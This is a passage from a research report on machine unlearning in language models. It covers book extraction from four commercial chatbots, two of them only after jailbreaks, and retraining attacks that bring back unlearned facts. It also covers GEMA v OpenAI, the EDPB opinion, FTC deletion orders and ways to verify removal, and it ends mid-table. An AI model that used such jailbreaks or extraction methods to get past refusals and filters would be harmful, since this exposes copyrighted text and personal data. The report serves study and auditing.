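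The layers can also cover different weaknesses. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model protected it when someone supplied the missing facts, and the filtering still protected it against retraining. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that several safety measures together can reduce a model's abilities more than any one of them would, so a company would have to test the combination.

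A company that serves a model can also partly address the problem of overlap by giving users different levels of access. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original. O'Brien and colleagues propose serving everyone a model without the dangerous knowledge, but letting it consult a database of that knowledge when it answers trusted users. With the database, the company would not need to keep a dangerous model in service, but it would still have to decide whom to trust.

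Fine-tuning can undo unlearning, even when the training text is harmless, so a company that lets customers train its model has to test each customer's version before serving it. The company could repeat the unlearning after the customer's training, as Li and colleagues propose, but this might remove some of what the customer wanted to add.

### Models with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or control what anyone does with them. Users can remove any screening, compress the model, retrain it or supply missing facts, and try as many settings as they like. Unlearning alone offers very little protection under these conditions. It may stop a casual user who downloads the model and asks a direct question. But people with no interest in weapons could unintentionally remove even that protection through ordinary fine-tuning, and share the result.

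Filtering works better than unlearning alone, and distillation may too. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt. A developer deciding whether to publish a model protected only by unlearning should therefore judge the risk by what the model could do before the unlearning. For a filtered model, the fairer measure is what it can do after long retraining and with the missing facts in the prompt.

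## What deployed systems and legal cases show

A company that keeps its weights private can control what users see without removing anything from the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of commercial systems do this by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. The researchers encountered both safeguards when they tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial systems in 2025. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first. Gemini sometimes stopped partway through a book and returned an empty answer, with a link to Google's documentation of a guardrail against reciting copyrighted material.

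In that documentation, the company itself states that it uses an output filter. Developers can also act earlier by choosing the training data. Phi 4's developers, for example, did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

It is harder to tell whether companies use unlearning. People connected with them study it. Microsoft researchers took part in Gupta and colleagues' attacks on TOFU models, and fellows on an Anthropic programme examined 23 unlearned models. Microsoft's research site also lists a paper by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. But this research doesn't show that the companies apply unlearning to their products. Users notice a refusal or an empty answer, whereas a model that has unlearned a song may answer much like one that never memorised it. A company could therefore use unlearning without anyone outside noticing, so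 a lack of publications on the subject isn't evidence that it doesn't.

### Books recovered from four commercial systems

Ahmed and colleagues tested thirteen books between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States, and they chose most of the thirteen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. For each book, they gave the system the opening words and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after one.

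To score the output, the researchers looked for stretches that matched the book word for word and joined those separated by only a few words. They then discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, because short matches can arise by chance. The score is

matching words in the remaining passages ÷ words in the book

The score counts only passages that come in the same order as in the book and excludes words that differ, so it tends to understate how much text the model reproduced. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

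| System | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, of which only *1984* is in copyright. These cases are extreme, as most combinations of system and book gave 10 per cent or less. None of the systems could get past the opening of *The Duchess War*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. No system could continue it, which supports the view that the long passages came from memorised training data.

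Low percentages can still mean a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0 per cent of Harry Potter is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3 per cent of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, with settings the researchers tuned separately for each system, so they decline to say that any of the four is more robust than another. They also point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book than spending $120 to extract it from Claude. Another model had memorised the tested books unusually well, so the results are weak evidence about an average book.

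GPT-4.1 is the most instructive case for unlearning because its refusals in the main test concealed text it had memorised. It refused to continue after the first chapter, which is roughly what a user would see if OpenAI had removed the rest of the book. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after a refusal.

A complete failure to extract a book is also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, though its continuation used the book's characters and retold its opening scene. The model may never have memorised the wording, or it may have memorised it but not reproduced it under this procedure. The result could also have looked the same if OpenAI had removed the wording.

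High scores are easier to interpret. They show that the first Harry Potter book remained in the weights of these three models, whatever Anthropic, Google and xAI had done to them.

The researchers told the four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The figures are for models from 2025 and cannot be applied to models released since.

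### Promises to take a song back out

Musicians who license their work to an AI company may hear that the company can remove it later. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, a short article for the trade site Hypebot, Houghton (2026) reports that AI developers like to make this promise, but he names no company that has made it. Interspace Music's *Machine Unlearning Research Hub Launches to Challenge AI Music Deletion Promises* also describes such assurances as common. Both articles are about the Machine Unlearning Research Hub, a new research collection that Chris Castle of the blog MusicTechPolicy set up to compare the promises with the evidence.

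Castle's most useful point, as Houghton quotes him, is about the wording of contracts. A company that promises to remove a song from future training has not shown that it has removed the song's influence from its existing model. "We can remove your music" could mean leaving the song out of the next model or blocking tracks that sound too much like it, neither of which changes the current model's weights. A musician needs to know which the company is offering before asking whether it works.

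The Hub also takes a side in this dispute. Houghton recommends it to musicians as support for demanding payment and consent before training, and he repeats a comparison between unlearning a song and getting the eggs out of a baked cake. The comparison overstates the difficulty, because a developer who set up SISA before training could delete a recording exactly. Castle's doubts are reasonable for a music model that already exists.

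There is less research on music generators than on language models. *No Encore*, a 2025 workshop paper, gives preliminary results from what it describes as the first use of unlearning on a text-to-music model.

Success is also harder to define for music. CleanSlate can check whether a model continues a lyric with exactly the next 100 characters, but a generated track can copy a melody or a voice without repeating any part of the recording exactly. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*, on a musicians' union's demands for consent, notes that AI systems can imitate a performer's vocal timbre, phrasing and instrumental technique. A singer's voice is on every track she has recorded, so removing one song would do little to stop the imitation. Her songwriter might want only that song removed, including cover versions by other singers. The singer and the songwriter would need different forget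 sets, even though both requests concern the same recording.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) ruled for GEMA on almost every point.

The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Very simple questions, such as asking for the text or chorus of a song, had produced lyrics too long and complex for coincidence, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. GEMA therefore needed only the songs and the chatbot's answers, not the web pages from which the models learned the lyrics. Finding those pages would have been much harder. Jha and colleagues found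 text from a single song in at least 147 documents.

The Munich Regional Court found unlawful copying both in OpenAI's model and in the answers it gives to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to the headnotes of the judgment (LG München I, 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*), memorised lyrics count as a copy because the model holds them in physical form and someone can make them perceptible again by indirect means. This applies even though the weights encode probabilities rather than readable text. The court also held that Germany's exceptions for text and data mining did not cover OpenAI's copying, because they allow copying only for analysis.

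The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to a law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also held OpenAI liable for damages, with the amount to be determined later. The ruling is not final, and the summary lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

If the ruling stands, an output filter seems insufficient. Even a perfect filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, and CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* confirms that the court objected to the storage as well as the output. The limit to infrastructure in Germany might let OpenAI run the model on servers elsewhere and filter the answers that reach German users, though a German court might not accept that reading. OpenAI could also avoid the technical problem by paying to license the lyrics, which is what GEMA says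 it wants technology companies to do.

Unlearning might remove the stored copy, but the court's reasoning makes it hard to know when it has succeeded. If a model outputs the lyrics in response to a simple question, it must contain them. If the same question later fails, the lyrics may be gone, or the model may still contain them but no longer output them. Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on other facts, and recovered most of the unlearned ones. If an engineer could restore lyrics in a similar way, one could argue that the model still contains them in a form that can be made perceptible by indirect means. How much effort the recovery can take before that argument fails is a legal question that measures of forgetting can't settle.

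In practice, a rights holder who has access only to the chatbot would struggle to prove that a suppressed copy exists. US cases have also depended on what models produce. Ahmed and colleagues describe two judgments that held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. In both, the court noted that the plaintiffs had not brought convincing evidence that the model could reproduce their works. So a company may considerably reduce its legal risk by suppressing output, even if the text is still in the weights.

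In a later judgment, on 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) prohibited a defendant from copying five pieces of music, and the chorus of a sixth, to train a music-generating model without the claimant's consent. The ban extends to copying in the United States, and each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. A company can comply with this part of the order by keeping the named works out of its next training run. This requires no unlearning and leaves any model it has already trained unchanged.

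### Personal data and the European regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation. In December 2024, it issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in response to questions from the Irish authority. The opinion advises regulators on how to treat AI models and does not order any particular company to act.

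One question was whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. The Board's answer is that it depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely (the Board's word for the likelihood is "insignificant"):

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time;
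2. that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The regulation does not cover the operation of a model that processes no personal data. Suppose a company trained a model on patients' records without a lawful basis, then made the model truly anonymous. The Board considers that the original violation should not affect whether the company can lawfully use the model afterwards. The company therefore has a strong incentive to claim that its unlearning worked.

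Deleting one patient's record would not make the model anonymous. The anonymity test covers everybody whose data went into training, so there is no forget set, and the company has to show that the model exposes none of them. An individual erasure request covers only that person's data. Velli (2024) notes in a commentary on the opinion that people can ask for erasure under Article 17 when a company has processed their data unlawfully. The patient has to say who she is, but only the company can search its training data for her, and it may find her under a misspelt name or in somebody else's record.

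Regulators can choose among several measures when a company has trained a model unlawfully. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and erasure, which can cover certain people's data, part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Before ordering a company to erase a model, the regulator must consider whether erasure is proportionate and whether the company could retrain instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining as a measure a regulator might order directly. An order to retrain without the unlawful data would require the retrained reference model itself, so an approximate unlearning method would not satisfy it.

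A filter could help meet the second condition for anonymity but probably not the first. The company can always bypass its own filter because it has the weights, and the Board considers the means available to the company itself. If the company publishes the weights, others can bypass the filter too.

To support a claim of anonymity, the company must give the regulator documentation. This can cover how it limited the personal data it collected and made people harder to identify, how it prevents extraction, and how well the model resists the best current attacks. The list is neither binding nor complete, but it is closer to the tests used in unlearning research than anything in the GEMA ruling, because extraction and membership-inference attacks are obvious ways to produce such evidence.

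Each test still needs a definition of "insignificant." If a model reveals a patient's diagnosis in one out of a thousand answers, an ordinary user will probably never see it, but someone who asks thousands of times probably will. Whether anyone is "reasonably likely" to do that depends on who would want the diagnosis and how easily they could automate the questions.

The opinion also affects companies that deploy somebody else's model. If the model still contains personal data, the Board expects them to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A hospital that has adapted an outside model may learn of such a finding after putting the model into service. It is then likely to have the model and perhaps a list of the people affected, but no other training data. Radić and colleagues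 showed that some deletion guarantees are impossible in this forget-only position, so the hospital would do better to ask the developer for a retrained model.

The Board's plans for 2024 and 2025 included further guidelines on anonymisation, pseudonymisation and the scraping of data for generative AI.

### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has used a simpler remedy. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face-recognition technology. The FTC alleged that it had used customers' photos for this without proper consent. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement took effect in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had to delete

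- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a picture of a face) for users who had not agreed to them;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm that it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, which includes their photos.

The third requirement avoids most of the difficulties of unlearning because it depends only on whether the company used the app's photos to develop the model. Nobody has to find a particular person's photos or work out how much they contributed. A new model trained from scratch on other data would comply, but an unlearned version of the old model would not, even if it matched the retrained reference perfectly, because Everalbum would still have used the photos to develop it. The wording also seems broad enough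 to cover a student model trained on an affected model's outputs, so distillation would probably not avoid the requirement.

FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the Everalbum order as a change of course. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement that earlier decisions had let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from improperly obtained data. He saw the order as a way to stop Everalbum from profiting by deception. It would have served that purpose even if the model had memorised nothing and no one could extract a photo from it.

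The same rule would be drastic for a large language model. If a few thousand documents in a training set of trillions of tokens were unlawful, the company would have to delete the entire model because it was developed "in part" with those documents. The EDPB's concern for proportionality leaves room for a smaller remedy. Everalbum's order has no such exception, though the FTC wrote it for one company and could write the next one differently.

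To show that it had complied, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury, and another sworn report after a year. The FTC can also demand records, interview staff and have its representatives pose as customers. The FTC agreed to publish the one-year report after the World Privacy Forum asked it to, according to the forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

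Everalbum, which has called itself Paravision since September 2021, covers the deletions in one sentence of that report, saying that it submitted the required statements on time. The company adds that it did not train the technology it now sells on data from Ever. It lists its data sources as public datasets, employees who gave written consent, and images bought from suppliers who must obtain consent.

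The public report contains what Paravision told the regulator, but it cannot confirm that no copy of an affected model survives on a forgotten server. Examining the current product's weights would not prove compliance either, because Thudi and colleagues showed that different training data can lead to nearly the same weights. The FTC's approach fits their conclusion that outsiders can audit only what a company did. Investigators can check the company's statement against training records and former employees' memories, and a false statement could lead to prosecution.

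A more recent case ended in deletion without an order. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave user photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train face-recognition models. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its sister company Match Group Americas in March 2026. The settlement required no payment and no deletion, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). Some Democrats complained that it was too weak. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Reuters reports in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) that Clarifai deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. Again, the public evidence is the company's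 own statement. If those models dated from soon after 2014, they were probably worth little by 2026, so their deletion doesn't show that a company would delete a current product as readily.

The FTC may be becoming less willing to use this remedy. Under its former chair Lina Khan, it often required companies to delete data or algorithms, including in settlements with Amazon, General Motors and Weight Watchers. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open.

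### How the three demands compare

The table compares the GEMA ruling, the EDPB opinion and the Everalbum order on the same four questions. None of the three tested a filter, so the answers about filters are inferences from the reasoning or wording of each.

| Question | GEMA v OpenAI | EDPB opinion | Everalbum order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to identify the data? | GEMA named nine songs but did not have to locate them in the model | A person asking for erasure identifies herself, and the company finds her data. For anonymity, the company answers for everyone in the training data | The FTC named the source, the Ever app, and the company had to find everything built from it |
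| What has to go? | The lyrics, from answers and from storage in Germany | It depends on the case: some people's data, the dataset or the model | Certain photos and face embeddings, and every model built even partly with the app's biometric data |
| Would a filter be enough? | Possibly for the answers, but not for the stored copy | Probably not by itself | No |
| How can the company show compliance? | Unclear: simple prompts can prove that lyrics are present but not that they are gone | Documentation for the regulator, including resistance to attacks | Sworn statements, backed by records and interviews |

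The same technical fix can satisfy one authority and fail another. If Everalbum had retrained without the app's photos and deleted the old model, it would have met the FTC's demand about models. If OpenAI retrained without every lyrics page that GEMA could point to, the new model might still reproduce the lyrics, and GEMA could prove it with the same simple questions. Suppressing the lyrics completely might satisfy GEMA, but suppression would not have helped Everalbum, because the FTC's order depended on how the company had built the model.

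TOFU and MUSE do not measure exactly what any of these authorities asked for. A company could include a forget-quality score in its file for a European regulator, but the regulator would also want to know how the model holds up against attacks the company did not choose. The Munich court would want to know whether the model still contains nine songs, and the FTC would want to know whether the company still has the model.

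Nobody in these cases asked a developer to remove a dangerous ability. When safety staff decide to remove one, they have no claimant to satisfy, and they judge whether the result is good enough themselves unless a regulator or outside evaluator steps in.

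## What a deployment would have to do, and how to test it

A company that receives a removal request may hold the data in parts of its product other than the model. A chatbot may search documents before it answers, remember facts about its users, call other programs and reuse saved answers. The documents, stored facts, programs and saved answers can each contain a song's lyrics or a patient's address. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to August 2026 and concludes that tests of the model alone cannot establish removal from the rest of the system or from its later versions.

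The survey compares studies in five layers, each of which asks a question.

1. Request semantics: what has to go, and what has to stay?
2. System scope: which parts of the product does the request cover?
3. Information locus: where in those parts is the information?
4. Intervention: what does the method change?
5. Evidence-backed claim: what do the tests show about the result?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forget her old address. The address may have been copied from the original record into a summary of her profile, and from there into a saved answer. If the company deletes only the record, the assistant can still reveal the address, and a backup could later restore the record. The company therefore has to find the items that contain the address, everything made from them, and anything that could restore them.

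In an experiment described in the survey, Lei and others (2026) measured this problem by planting made-up secrets in 50 long chat histories. The assistants stored both the raw conversations and summaries of them. Deleting only the raw conversations left word-for-word leakage scores of 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another in the worst-affected part of memory. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved these scores, and purging both kinds of memory reduced them to zero. The experiment did not test whether later conversations or updates could bring the secrets back.

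A second experiment in the survey removed 100 medical questions from both a model and its stored memory. Searches of the memory then found none of the questions, but the system still answered 73 per cent of them correctly. The removed questions may still have been influencing the system, or it may have answered from ordinary medical knowledge. Comparing its score with that of a model retrained without the questions would help to tell which.

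### Six kinds of evidence

The survey sorts the evidence for removal into six dimensions. The tests in the last column are illustrations for a song.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much of the target's influence remains | Ask for the lyrics |
| Specificity | Whether anything else changed | Ask for other songs, and for facts about this one |
| Utility | Whether the product still does its job | Run the usual tests of ability |
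| Robustness | Whether someone can get the target back | Rephrase the request, ask repeatedly, retrain the model |
| Persistence | Whether the removal lasts | Repeat the tests after each update |
| Completeness | Whether the work reached every part it had to | Check the search index, saved answers and backups |

Xu and colleagues checked nine studies, including TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, against this list. None had a full test of persistence or completeness, though some had partial ones. The ratings are the surveyors' own judgement, and the surveyors report no independent check.

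They also propose a strict rule for passing. The company sets limits in advance for leftover influence, loss of ability and unintended change. The system passes only if it stays within all three limits for every route by which the target could come out, under every attack and on every date in the test plan. If a company lists five routes, tests four and passes three, it reports 80 per cent of routes tested and 60 per cent passed, even though the request has failed. These percentages should be read with care, because a company could change them by counting its search index as ten routes instead of one.

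### One song through seven stages

The survey divides the work into seven stages: request, scope, localise, execute, propagate, verify and maintain. A hypothetical request from a music publisher illustrates them. This report bases the company's decisions in the example on the survey's advice and the evidence on songs.

The company first confirms that the publisher controls the lyrics, because attackers have used false removal requests to make models forget more than they should or to weaken their refusals. The company then writes down what the chatbot may still do. It should be able to discuss the song, and perhaps translate lyrics that a user pastes in. If the song quotes an old poem, the chatbot may still quote the poem. The company also sets its pass mark before anyone sees a result. If the pass mark were a one in 100,000 chance of continuing a given 100-character passage, 1,000 attempts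 would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success.

To set the scope, the company lists every part of the product that might contain the lyrics and notes which parts it controls. The list might include the current model, an older version that some customers still use, copies that customers have fine-tuned, the search index, saved answers and users' stored memories. If a partner runs the model on its own servers and writes that it has removed the song, the survey counts this as an acknowledgement, not as verified removal. The company cannot drop the partner from the list in order to pass.

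Next, the company traces the copies. Searching the index for the lyrics is easy, but CleanSlate showed how widely a song's text can spread through training documents. The company also needs records of which documents each summary and saved answer came from. Those records can preserve what the company is trying to delete, which is a bigger problem for a patient's history than for a song.

The company can add an output filter the same day and delete the lyrics pages from its index. If it also changes the weights, CleanSlate's results suggest it should cut the lyrics into passages at many different points and include out-of-copyright songs in the retained data.

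These changes then have to reach every copy, including compressed and fine-tuned versions of the model. If the company deletes a lyrics page on Monday and clears its saved answers on Friday, users can still get the lyrics in between. A server that was offline all week may restore the old index when it reconnects.

To verify the removal, the company tests the complete product, then tests the model with the filter and search switched off. If the lyrics appear only when search is on, they probably come from the search index and not the model's weights. If a prompt produces no reproduction in 3,000 attempts, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the chance per attempt is below one in 1,000. Showing that the chance is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts, so the company should calculate the probability directly from the model where it can.

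The company can now record a claim that matches its tests: "On 1 March, with the filter off, version 4.2 gave each tested passage a probability below 1 in 100,000. We have not tested the partner's copy." It has to repeat the tests after a new model version, a rebuilt index or another removal request. If the publisher later licenses the song, the company should not count the lyrics' return as a failure.

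### When requests keep coming

Once the company has removed one song, other publishers will probably ask too. If legal deadlines allow, it can collect their requests into regular rounds, as *ICCU* (2026) assumes. *ICCU* also requires that the order of requests not affect the final result, and that a new request not undo earlier removals or reduce the model's general ability.

In the 2024 experiments on MUSE, gradient ascent and NPO did not meet the last of these conditions. Knowledge of the retained articles tended to fall over the four successive requests, and Lee and colleagues found the same when a single forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens.

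Computing time was a much smaller problem. NPO with ordinary training on retained text took 7.59 seconds per step of 65,536 tokens on eight A40 processors, compared with 4.14 seconds for plain gradient ascent. At that rate, ten passes over 0.8 million tokens take about 15 minutes with NPO. This excludes the time to find the forget set and test the result, which could easily take longer.

Handling requests one after another can do more damage than handling each separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared the two at similar levels of forgetting. The model lost more ability per request when requests were handled in sequence, and the gap grew as the sequence continued. The paper attributes this to overlap between requests. If two songs share phrases, removing the first partly removes the second, so the same amount of training on the second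 is more than it needs.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, report that gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B after one request, but that accuracy on both forgotten and retained material fell sharply within 25 requests. Their method, FIT, handles up to 300 requests in a row, while earlier studies typically tested fewer than ten.

1. It skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. This check is meant to catch cases such as "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", which look alike but identify different people.
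2. It measures how strongly the model's loss reacts to small changes in the input, then chooses a gentler unlearning method for text with a strong reaction.
3. It changes only the layers that seem to matter most for that request.

On Llama-3-8B, FIT beat two earlier methods for handling repeated unlearning requests by up to 0.09 on its forgetting score and 0.08 on its retention score, both on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion weights and report that the models still scored well on mathematics and general knowledge after hundreds of requests.

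This is the longest test of its kind, but it used synthetic text that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such text is easier to remove than what a model learned in its main training. FIT also compares each new request with all earlier ones, so the company must keep the earlier text, or at least numerical summaries of it, after promising to delete it.

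A method can also look good on the first request and fail on later ones. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to SimNPO that separates the model's internal representations of forgotten and retained text. The table shows scores after each of four requests on MUSE's news articles. Higher is better on both measures.

| Measure | Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
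|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge | SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| | SimNPO with full added term | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| | SimNPO with weaker added term | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Forgetting | SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| | SimNPO with full added term | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

SimNPO lost 37 per cent of its retained knowledge over the four requests, while the version with the full added term lost only 3 per cent but got steadily worse at forgetting. The version with the weaker term is more worrying, because a developer who chose settings after one request might well have picked it. It had kept more knowledge than the full version at that point, but by the fourth request it had lost 87 per cent.

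Other recent results are more encouraging, though they cover only a few rounds. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU questions in five rounds, and its results on those questions stayed close to those of retraining. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removed four topics in turn, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, from three models with little loss of general ability. It used settings chosen on one topic and one model, which is closer to what a company could do than tuning for every request. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) ran three successive removals, including one series about Harry Potter characters, and reports that earlier removals held at each step.

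*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* addresses the return of previously unlearned content. Its method restricts each update so that, to a first approximation, the update does not interfere with earlier unlearning. The method does not need the earlier forget data. On TOFU and RWKU, it preserved more of the model's ability than the methods it builds on, and forgetting was no weaker.

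Testing also takes more work as requests accumulate. If a company handles requests in monthly rounds and, after each round, retests that round and all earlier ones, it runs one set of tests in the first month, 36 in the thirty-sixth, and 666 over the three years. The company could instead return to the original model and apply all the requests together, which avoids a long chain of updates. But it would have to keep the original model and every forget set, and MUSE suggests that a large combined request would also damage the model.

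*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) argues that formal guarantees for a sequence of requests need their own comparison model, because each released model results from a history of both learning and unlearning. In its tests on handwritten characters, the certified protection held for independent requests. Dependent requests could lack that protection if the provider certified them separately.

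### Who can check the work

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, divide verification into behavioural checks, which use a model's answers, and parametric checks, which use its weights or quantities derived from them. They warn that a model can pass one check and fail another. A company that runs several checks can therefore publish only the favourable results.

The requester can usually test only the chatbot. If a publisher asks for the song and gets a long, exact answer, something in the product still supplies the lyrics, though it may be web search rather than the model. A refusal shows much less. Some checks work only if the owner planted data before training, such as an invented line hidden in a page of lyrics. If the chatbot completes that line, the page or a copy of it probably reached the model. However, the company could suppress the planted line and leave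 the rest.

An outside auditor can ask many more questions. If the company also provides token probabilities and switches off its filters, the auditor can calculate how likely the model is to produce each passage and run membership-inference attacks. The company could still give the auditor a different model from the one customers use, so the auditor should also send some questions through ordinary accounts. The attacks can also raise false alarms, so Xu and colleagues recommend trying each one on text that the model never learned. If the attack "recovers" that text too, the attack itself is producing the answer.

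An auditor with the weights can retrain the model on some forgotten facts and see whether others return, as Deeb and Roger did, or compress the model and test it again. The auditor has to do the same to the comparison model. Training records show which documents the company says it used, but the company can forge them, so the auditor also needs independent evidence such as storage records and staff interviews. Access to the weights from before and after unlearning also carries a risk, because comparing them can reveal what the company removed.

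Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a company could offer the requester. They have the company compute, for each text,

gap = average over tokens of (log p₀ − log p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a token and p is the unlearned model's. If the gaps are clearly larger for the requested text than for retained text, the company has evidence that it changed the model's treatment of the requested text in particular.

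A comparison of eleven methods on TOFU's 10 per cent split found that none did well on all four criteria, which were forgetting the requested text, retaining other knowledge, providing evidence of the removal and hiding the removal from outsiders. NPO and UNDIAL failed only on retaining other knowledge. Gradient ascent failed to separate requested from retained text, perhaps because it had changed both.

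As a remedy, Tiwary and colleagues train the model until the average gap on requested text reaches 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. The chatbot then drafts answers with the original model, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap. They report better average scores on all four criteria, although retained knowledge still falls short of the retrained model's.

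However, the product now relies on a model that still contains the requested data. A company could show the publisher a large gap while keeping the lyrics on its servers, which the Munich court objected to in the GEMA case. The company has also trained the model to pass this check. Retraining without the record, meanwhile, may produce almost no gap if the record is commonplace. The gap is therefore evidence that the company changed its model, but only weak evidence that it deleted anything.

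### What each fix lets a company claim

The comparison below is a synthesis, and applies to the song after the relevant tests have succeeded.

| Fix | What the company may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The product did not give users the lyrics in these tests | The model no longer contains the lyrics |
| Weight update | This version of the model did not produce the lyrics in these tests, even without a filter | The lyrics have gone from the weights, or will stay gone after further training |
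| Retraining | The company trained this model without the documents it identified | The model cannot produce the lyrics |

The third claim is about the company's procedure, and the other two are about results. The company may have missed near-copies of the song, so a retrained model needs the same output tests as the other models.

A filter is the quickest of the three and leaves the model's abilities intact, though it can block harmless answers. Lizzo and Heck consider full retraining infeasible in most cases, and SISA rarely practical for large language models. For the publisher's song, the company could reasonably add a filter now and leave the identified documents out of the next model it already planned to train. A weight update makes more sense if customers will run the model without the filter, or if a court requires removal from the model itself.

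### A test that drops the six assumptions

Existing experiments each relax one or two of the six assumptions behind benchmark scores, usually with different models and methods. A better test would relax them one at a time on the same model, and then all together. No single source sets out the protocol below. It takes three elements from the survey: limits set in advance, retests after updates, and comparison models that receive the same treatment. The starting point of a title and lyrics comes from CleanSlate, and the long stream of requests comes from work such as FIT. The division into two teams and the combined test are this report's synthesis.

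A scoring team writes 100 songs and mixes exact copies, near-copies, quotations and reviews of them into the main training data of a small language model. It trains one model on everything and trains reference models without the lyrics that a separate team will later have to unlearn. The reference models still train on the reviews, because the task is to suppress the lyrics, not to remove knowledge about the songs. Planting the songs in the main training data takes more computation than fine-tuning a model on them, but fine-tuning would test only a more superficial kind of memory.

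In the baseline, the unlearning team receives everything that TOFU would supply. Each row after that withholds something.

| Assumption dropped | What the unlearning team does not get | Comparison model | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set is complete | The list of planted documents; it gets only titles and lyrics | Trained without any copy or near-copy of the requested lyrics | Share of planted documents found, requested lyrics still reproduced, other songs lost |
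| The original data are at hand | Retained data and training records | The same reference, and the baseline model unlearned with full data | Extra loss of ability, and distance from the reference |
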